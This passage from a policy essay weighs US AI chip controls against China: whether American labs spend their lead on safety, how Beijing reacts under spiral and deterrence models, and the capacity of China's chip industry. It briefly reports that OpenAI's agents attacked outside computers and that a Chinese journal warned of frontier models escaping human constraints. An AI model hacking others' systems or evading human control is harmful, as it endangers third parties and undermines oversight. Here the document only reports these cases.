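The controls could also make China less interested in keeping the agreement. Gan first assumes that each country would get half of the strategic control if the race resumed. If the leader expects 55 per cent instead, the follower gains less from cooperation and has more reason to cheat, and the agreement is worth keeping for only about 11 months. Denial lengthens the time for a response but may also worsen China's prospects. We cannot tell from the model which effect is larger. The model also holds compute growth fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that China responds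 to the controls by building more chips of its own.

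## Check whether the lead is being spent on safety

American developers used very little of their lead over China for safety in 2026. In the clearest case, Anthropic decided to postpone training a model by at least six weeks, which forecasters expect to delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. No federal law limits how fast developers may advance AI. The case for denying China chips depends on developers using their lead for safety work, which they have mostly not done so far.

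### What spending a lead would look like

A country can spend a lead in four main ways, and some are easier to see from outside than others.

- Delay a model. A developer can start training later or hold back a finished model for more testing. The delay costs less than its length suggests if the company's other research carries on.
- Move compute and staff to safety research. Companies announce staff moves more readily than they publish how they divide their chips, and a safety team without chips can't do much.
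- Keep new models out of AI research. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. A company that keeps its newest model away from this work gives up some speed.
- Pass a law that slows all American developers.

Only the law directly uses the lead over China that chip controls are meant to create, because a company acting alone has to worry about closer American rivals.

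### July to September 2026

On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Willison (2026) describes the signatories as worried about intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress, which suggests that they don't have months to spare.

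OpenAI had already paused training for a while. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was forced to do so because its agents had attacked outside computers, an incident the company disclosed on 21 July (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The accident is enough to explain the pause, with or without a lead over China.

In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. None of the three laws had imposed a limit of this kind.

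Amodei published his call for a slowdown eight days later. He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent suspects that a slower frontier mainly protects the companies already on it. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but giving them access doesn't slow the company's progress.

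President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September, calling it a "sick conspiracy" and saying the United States must keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that he also said only China would welcome a slowdown, that existing law gave the government enough power over AI companies, and that AI and data centres were growing fast because America was ahead. But Chinese state media called the proposal a strategy of containment (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

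Amodei's political argument is that a lead would weaken the objection that China wins if America slows down. Trump's response is some evidence against this, because he agreed that America was ahead and treated the lead as a reason to keep going. He may have had other reasons, since AI executives and investors are among the largest donors to a political committee aligned with him. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September said it would be good to slow AI development, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

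His opposition also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that developers would need a common definition of pacing, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused to join. Even defining pacing is difficult, because it could refer to what models can do, how much compute is used for research, or how a company divides its resources between serving customers and building new systems. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which some people think the president could use to stop them.

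### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The companies agreed to let auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking other people's computers.

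The Accord provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could pass every audit and still train its next model as soon as chips were available. The text allows for future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start". On the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

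The audits may still reduce the danger. If they catch a fault that a company would have missed, everyone gains, and the company loses little of its lead. But companies could do this kind of safety work without a lead, so it can't count as a benefit of chip controls.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the delay: improving the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

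Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Under this wording, Anthropic could still use the new model for safety research during those two weeks.

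Some safety work may preserve as much of the American lead as it uses up. Better security for the weights, for example, protects the public and also makes it harder for China to steal the model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks also roughly fits his 2025 example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. That is a quarter of the lead, and a quarter of today's seven-month lead would be about seven and a half weeks.

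### How much time these measures buy

The length of a training delay is a poor guide to how long it holds back dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. The figures are medians with wide ranges. The last column compares them with a seven-month American lead.

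| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | About 1% |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | 7% |
| | About 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 13% |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | 29% |
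| | About 3.5 to 5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 50 to 71% |

The training delay buys so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect, but only slightly.

A waiting period delays a company more because it applies to every new model. The delay is still less than 14 days each time, since researchers keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the last. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so the company loses nearly five days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six generations of models, which would bring the total to about four weeks. Häggström considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate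 and wants development to stop.

Anthropic was also speeding up, by enough that a delay of a few days made little difference. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

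*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes the 60 to 90 day wait as one of five principles for legislation. The wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and an agency could lengthen it. Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

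This rule is the best example of a safety measure the controls could allow time for. If the controls account for two to four months of America's seven-month lead, the lead without them would be three to five months, and a law that delayed American developers by 3.5 to 5 months would use up most or all of it. With the controls, they would still be two to three and a half months ahead. Someone who thinks Congress will pass such a law therefore has a good safety reason to support the controls. Leicht, writing in September, thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

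The calculation assumes that Chinese developers maintain their pace while American ones wait. *America First* suggests that Chinese developers might slow down too, because some of their progress may depend on the American models they can see and copy. If so, American developers could slow down together and keep more of their lead than the table implies. The essay describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. It also describes a scenario in which companies release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to make progress internally. That might preserve the lead, but it would do little to reduce the danger that a company loses control of a model it hasn't released.

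### How long a slowdown has to be

Even the 60 to 90 day rule falls far short of what either side in the argument over pacing thinks is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China.

The lead is also too short for most of Amodei's range. Even if American developers spent all of the 6 to 12 months he credits them with, they would gain at most a year. Gaining more would require a longer lead or some cooperation from China, and he asks for both. The controls contribute two to four months, between a twelfth and a third of the time he wants.

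Part of the disagreement is about how far the risk must be reduced. A year could be enough to reduce a risk greatly but not to make it very small. But Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and the two sides do conflict on that claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as believing that excellent day-to-day practice and a moderate amount of caution are enough. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even if AI helps with the research.

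Experience with stronger models should help decide between them. If extra months of work reliably fix known faults, and the next model doesn't have worse ones, Amodei's estimate becomes more believable. But if each generation fails in ways nobody tested for, a year spent repairing current models may not protect anyone from models two generations later.

Someone who accepts the longer estimate can still support chip controls, but for a different reason. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Chip controls could help with that last resort, but they cannot provide the many years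 he thinks are necessary.

### What safety rules cost

Most of the safety rules that American legislators have considered cost far less than a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities such as hacking infrastructure, and report what they find. The essay guesses that the tests might cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a GPT-6-generation model. People working at AI companies suggested 1 per cent of the training cost once staff time, complexity and delay were included, and the essay allows another 1 per cent for the next round of rules.

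A tenfold compute lead would then shrink to about 9.8 times. If compute doubles every seven months, that is a loss of 7 × log2(10/9.8) months, or about six days. Even if the rules added 10 per cent to the cost of training, they would shorten the lead by only about a month. By comparison, the essay cites a calculation that generous chip sales to China could cut America's advantage in new compute from a factor of 10–30 to about 2.

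This is a good answer to anyone who opposes testing and disclosure because of China, but it doesn't show that safety work in general causes little delay. Running a test causes little delay, but acting on a bad result can take months. The six months that OpenAI spent making GPT-4 safer would use up nearly all of the present American lead, and the 60 to 90 day rule would use up at least half.

Opponents cite China against both kinds of rule. Astral Codex Ten points out that some of them, such as Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, also want to sell China more chips. Someone who holds both positions probably isn't judging each policy by its effect on the lead, so a longer lead is unlikely to change their mind. Some legislators may be easier to persuade. Three states passed frontier AI laws despite the argument about China, though those laws don't slow development much.

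### What would show that a lead caused a delay

Anthropic's six-week delay could have several causes unrelated to China. Amodei says the company wanted to meet a higher standard. He also believes that visible caution attracts good recruits and pushes rivals to copy it, and a voluntary delay strengthens his case for legislation. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and their price rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but the delay evidently didn't put investors off. In the announcement, Amodei uses the gap with Chinese models to gauge how much ground Anthropic loses by waiting six weeks, not to explain why it could wait.

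The timing of delays would be better evidence. If a lead lets labs be more cautious, delays should grow when the gap with China grows and shrink when a Chinese model comes close. Nearly the opposite happened in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and news outlets declared the American lead over, yet that month OpenAI paused training and more than a thousand employees asked for ways to slow down. The hacking incident probably explains most of this, so these events don't refute the theory, but they show that fear can produce a delay when the lead looks small.

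Comparing companies would also help, but the leading developer may delay longest because its American rivals are behind, whatever China is doing. Isolating the effect of the gap with China would require a period in which that gap changed while the gaps between American companies stayed about the same. One could then check whether all of those companies changed their testing times.

The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies. Managers who are using a lead for safety must at some point discuss how long they can wait before a Chinese developer catches up. Embedded evaluators with access to internal messages could check whether these discussions happen, and whether the time and chips saved go to safety research or to an earlier start on the next model. A company could also commit in advance, for example to two extra months of testing for as long as independent tests show Chinese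 models are at least six months behind.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide a test. Some analysts expect it to widen the US lead during 2027. If it does, and American developers still delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, they will not have used the extra lead for safety.

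## Judge whether denial provokes Beijing or restrains it

American developers have so far used little of their lead to improve safety, so even a moderate rise in Chinese hostility could make the controls harmful on balance. China has retaliated since 2022, mainly by restricting mineral exports. But it has kept talking to Washington about AI, and there is little sign that the controls have made its leaders race towards superintelligence.

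### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how this can set even peaceful governments against each other. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

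The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the American lead in AI as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a country with better models can also attack more effectively, and Beijing has to allow for that.

Governments make the dilemma worse when they don't realise how threatening they look. In 1949 US secretary of state Dean Acheson told senators that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's protests as proof of bad intentions. Jervis also warns against the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to settle them, with disastrous results.

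Jervis had already described both mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). An MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarises them as two models:

- Spiral model: a state punishes an insecure rival and expects it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the state punishes it harder.
- Deterrence model: a state makes concessions to an ambitious rival and expects to satisfy it. The rival concludes that threats work, demands more, and ignores the state's warnings when it finally stands firm.

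The handout also lists conditions that help decide which model fits. Applied to China and AI chips, they don't agree.

| Condition | China and AI chips | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rival an aggressor, and does it know it? | Disputed: Beijing threatens Taiwan but regards it as Chinese territory | Unclear |
| Does the rival think its demand is legitimate? | Yes, it wants to buy commercial products | Concessions |
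| Is the rival strong? | Yes, so it may think its threats won any concession | Firmness |
| Do the things conceded add up? | Yes, each chip adds to China's computing power | Firmness |

Both models are about changing a rival's behaviour. Chip controls can also deny China computing power even if Beijing becomes more hostile, so they can fail as a threat and still do what their supporters want. They are less promising as a way to force China into an agreement. China has lived without the best American chips for four years, and Jervis argues that coercion tends to fail in the short run if the rival can live with a breakdown in cooperation. He adds that coercion later convinces the rival that it faces an aggressor.

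### Where AI chips fit

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether governments can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. Combining these two factors gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Most dangerous: arms races and early attacks are likely | States alarm each other, but both can be fairly secure |
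| Offensive and defensive measures look different | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest |

AI chips belong in the top row. The same H100 can help train a translation service, a program that repairs security holes or one that exploits them. Jervis notes that governments worry more about a rival's new railway if it has no commercial use. AI chips have enormous commercial use, so buying them reveals very little about a country's intentions.

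Withholding chips is just as ambiguous. A US government would do it whether it wanted only to slow China's weapons programmes or to keep China poor. Broader controls make these motives harder to tell apart. The November 2026 rule, for example, restricts large-scale chip rental to any company headquartered in China, including online retailers as well as missile designers.

Other American measures should alarm Beijing less than a chip ban does, because they are easier to recognise as defensive. Better security for model weights stops China from stealing American models without hindering its own research, and repairing vulnerable software protects Americans without weakening anyone.

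Nobody knows whether AI will favour attack or defence. If a few months' lead let one country disarm another, attack would have the advantage and being second would be intolerable. If the follower could copy the leader's methods and still retaliate with nuclear weapons, it could safely wait. Jervis treats nuclear forces that can survive an attack as equivalent to a strong defence. Those forces would be less reassuring if AI made missile submarines much easier to find.

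Governments' beliefs can matter as much as the truth. In 1914 European leaders wrongly expected attackers to win quickly, so they hurried to attack. When American officials later debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union built one first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

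American rhetoric may push Beijing towards the more frightening belief about AI. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. That argument and Paul Triolo's warning about Taiwan are reasons to worry about controls that work very well, but they are not evidence of what Beijing plans.

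Reassuring Beijing would be difficult too. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offensive and defensive measures can be told apart and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. AI chips fail at least the first condition. Any chip sale large enough to prove American goodwill would also strengthen China's military.

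### What each model predicts

Neither model was written for AI, so the predictions below are an application of them.

| After Washington tightens a control | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI spending | Jumps, with the state paying for much of it | Follows earlier plans |
| Military use of AI | Beijing moves resources from civilian to military projects | Follows earlier plans, with fewer chips |
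| Retaliation | Grows with each round | Stays limited while Washington is firm and grows after it gives way |
| Willingness to talk | Beijing breaks off talks | Beijing keeps talking and may offer more |
| Official attitude to AI risk | Beijing dismisses the risk as an excuse for containment | Beijing becomes more interested in limits that would also bind the leader |

Relaxing a control is another way to test the two models. Beijing should become more cooperative if the spiral model is right, and ask for more concessions if the deterrence model is right.

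### Retaliation grew until late 2025

| US step | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip controls | December 2022: complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023: second package | Three days later: licences for graphite exports |
| December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 more companies | Next day: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
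| September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | October 2025: licences for rare earths, even in some goods made abroad |
| May 2026: guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | June 2026: protest |
| November 2026: remote access rule | Next day: protest and threat of countermeasures |

In 2023 China also barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

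The first four rows look like a spiral, but at the end of October 2025 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both the rule on subsidiaries and the new rare earth licences for a year. A believer in the deterrence model could say that Washington had given way to a threat and should have expected a bolder China in 2026.

When Washington closed another gap in its chip rules in spring 2026, China's commerce ministry urged it to "correct its erroneous practices" but made no threats, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The ministry responded more harshly in November to restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. It promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, though it also asked for a return to consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry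 called the rule economic coercion and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Retaliation may also have grown because China became better at it. Its export control law took effect only in December 2020, and officials needed time to learn which minerals American companies could not easily replace. They also restricted mineral exports in response to Trump's tariffs in April 2025, so not all of the escalation was about chips.

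Mineral restrictions raise costs for American chipmakers and arms manufacturers, but they don't make a Chinese developer skip a safety test. They show that denial does diplomatic and economic harm. They would make AI more dangerous only if the dispute spread or changed how Chinese developers work.

### Beijing turned down chips it could buy

After Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in July 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. In September, regulators told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. More than a year later,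 Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, according to AsiaOne.

This fits poorly with a simple spiral model, because easing a control did not bring cooperation. One explanation, from Jervis, is that governments may resist trade even when it would benefit them, because they know it gives other countries leverage over them. Washington had already cut off the H20 once and could do so again.

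The deterrence model has some support too. In August 2025, only weeks after the H20 concession, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Huawei needs that memory to make its own AI chips, so Beijing was asking for a part that would reduce its dependence on the United States while discouraging purchases of the H20, a finished chip that would increase it.

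A punishment can also suit the country that receives it. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis illustrates this with the folk tale of Br'er Rabbit, who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he is at home. American rules gave some help to Chinese officials who wanted companies to buy Huawei's chips, which may be one reason Beijing's protests were often stronger than its actions.

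### Talks survived the controls

Beijing breaks off talks when it is angry enough. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. It has not responded to chip controls this way. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks after Washington tightened the controls in October 2023. A year later, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

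Trump and Xi went slightly further in 2026. After their Washington summit in September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is weak evidence of either country's plans, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

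Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect. Two days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported the Chinese commerce ministry's threat of retaliation in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. The summit still went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety.

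Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. A promise to keep a human involved is hard to check because an outsider cannot see whether an officer studied a target or just pressed a button. None of the reported agreements limits computing power or the speed of AI development.

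The meetings are evidence against the prediction that tighter controls will end talks. They don't show that the controls made Beijing more willing to talk, because the leaders had other reasons to meet. In Shenzhen they also discussed tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American farm products and an extension of their trade truce. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip rules to test the improvement in relations.

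Chinese anger about chips also did not appear to be the main obstacle to a stronger agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Xi's appeal did not commit him to anything, and he might have refused a detailed proposal, but Washington did not make one.

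### China protests about chips and still worries about AI

Amodei's September 2026 essay called for both an AI slowdown and tighter chip controls. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who notes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post like White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Amodei of fearmongering and said confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The News International that Beijing sees an irony in Washington asking for cooperation while withholding the computing power needed for it.

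These replies support the critics of denial on one point, that an American who asks for restraint and containment together makes it easy for Beijing to reject both. But public statements are weak evidence of what officials believe, and the ministries would probably have protested under either model.

Chinese institutions also kept warning about AI itself. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese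 outlet.

After four years of chip controls, Beijing still does not dismiss AI risk as an American trick. A sceptic could answer that China, being in second place, has an interest in frightening the United States into slowing down. Laws that bind Chinese developers would be better evidence of Beijing's concern, because China would give something up by passing them. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not produce one, so a promise to speed up legislation deserves some caution.

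### Why spending and military plans don't settle it

The sharp rise in Chinese AI spending after the controls seems to have had other causes. Alibaba announced its three-year investment plan in February 2025, more than two years after the first chip rule and one month after DeepSeek released R1. American companies, which faced no shortage of legal chips, were also increasing their spending.

Beijing's ambitions also predate the controls. In 2017 it set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese military was already spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Higher spending today would fit both models, since China could be arming against the United States out of insecurity or carrying out the plan it already had.

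Starting the comparison in 2022 leaves out earlier American controls. Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. Some of the plans Beijing made before the first AI chip rule may therefore have been reactions to those controls.

China can be insecure and ambitious at once. Jervis points out that a state with a large arsenal may be an aggressor or a frightened state that would disarm if others were conciliatory and arm further if they confronted it. Washington could find out which describes China by supplying chips and watching what happened, but if China proved to be an aggressor, China would keep the chips.

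The word "spiral" covers different problems. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* treats spirals that come from the security dilemma as a distinct type, in which a state protects itself with measures it knows will threaten others. Better explanations of American motives could help if Beijing had misunderstood the controls, but they would help much less if both governments understood each other well and still felt unsafe.

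### Are China's leaders racing towards superintelligence?

Scholars disagree about China's aims, partly because they look at different people. *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University, concluded from an expert review of Chinese scientific papers that Chinese scientists were genuinely working towards AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also described AGI as his company's goal, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it Alibaba's first priority.

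Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree, as do Rendall and colleagues, and government policy mostly supports them. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread the use of AI across the economy, which a government can want without expecting one model to decide the balance of power. The plan's target is more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

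Both sides may be right, since researchers and companies can pursue AGI while the government mainly wants useful products. That could change quickly, because the state has enough influence over Chinese companies to pool their chips for a single project if it decided superintelligence was close.

Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia chips is perhaps the best evidence that it hasn't concluded that superintelligence will arrive within two or three years and let the winner dominate the world. A government that believed this would probably buy every chip it could and worry about dependence later. The evidence is imperfect, because Chinese companies could also smuggle chips or rent them abroad. If the November rule closes off much of the rental market and China still buys few H200s, the evidence that it isn't racing will be stronger. A sudden rush of orders encouraged by Beijing would be more worrying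 than another angry statement from the commerce ministry.

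## Estimate how far denial speeds up an independent Chinese chip industry

US controls have brought Chinese chipmakers more customers but limited how many chips they can make. Huawei, the largest of them, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China therefore still needs foreign chips, which gives Washington leverage to limit or monitor Chinese AI development. Critics say denial uses up this leverage by pushing China to make its own chips.

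### Where the leverage comes from

Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, thinks American leverage rests more on chipmaking machines than on chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he says five companies make the vast majority of advanced equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2020, the first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and the Biden administration then applied the rule to a whole country.

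As long as China buys from these companies or their customers, the United States and its allies can count the sales, attach conditions to them or stop them. Stopping sales takes effect slowly because chips already in China keep running, and McGuire puts the lag at a few years. An American cloud company can cut off access to rented chips without this lag, though the podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, pointed out that the company first has to know which customers are Chinese.

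A separate Chinese supply would also make it harder to enforce limits that both governments wanted. Suppose they agreed that each would add at most 3 million H100-equivalents a year. If China imported 2 million and made 1 million, the sellers' records would cover the imports, and a 20 per cent error in estimating Chinese production would be 200,000. If China made all 3 million, the same error would be 600,000, enough for a very large hidden data centre. Washington would then want inspectors inside Chinese chip factories. Beijing might refuse, and it would have trouble proving that it was keeping to the limit even if it was.

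### What China can make in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's total computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal that of 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

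High-bandwidth memory is the main shortage. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's output by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

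About a third of the chips therefore use foreign memory, and they provide over 40 per cent of the computing power because the 910C is the most powerful model. Much of this memory came from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks of memory to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls.

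China's best hope of replacing foreign high-bandwidth memory is CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's model, this rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI puts Chinese memory two generations behind the best, while Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it one generation behind.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the processors. Its most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older equipment, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

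Patel and colleagues called SMIC's yields (the share of chips that work) "poor" in 2025, without giving a figure. Defects lower yields most for large chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, if 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips made the same way will work. This may explain why Huawei shrank the pieces of silicon in its processors from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. By the same arithmetic, that would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent, but make the chip weaker.

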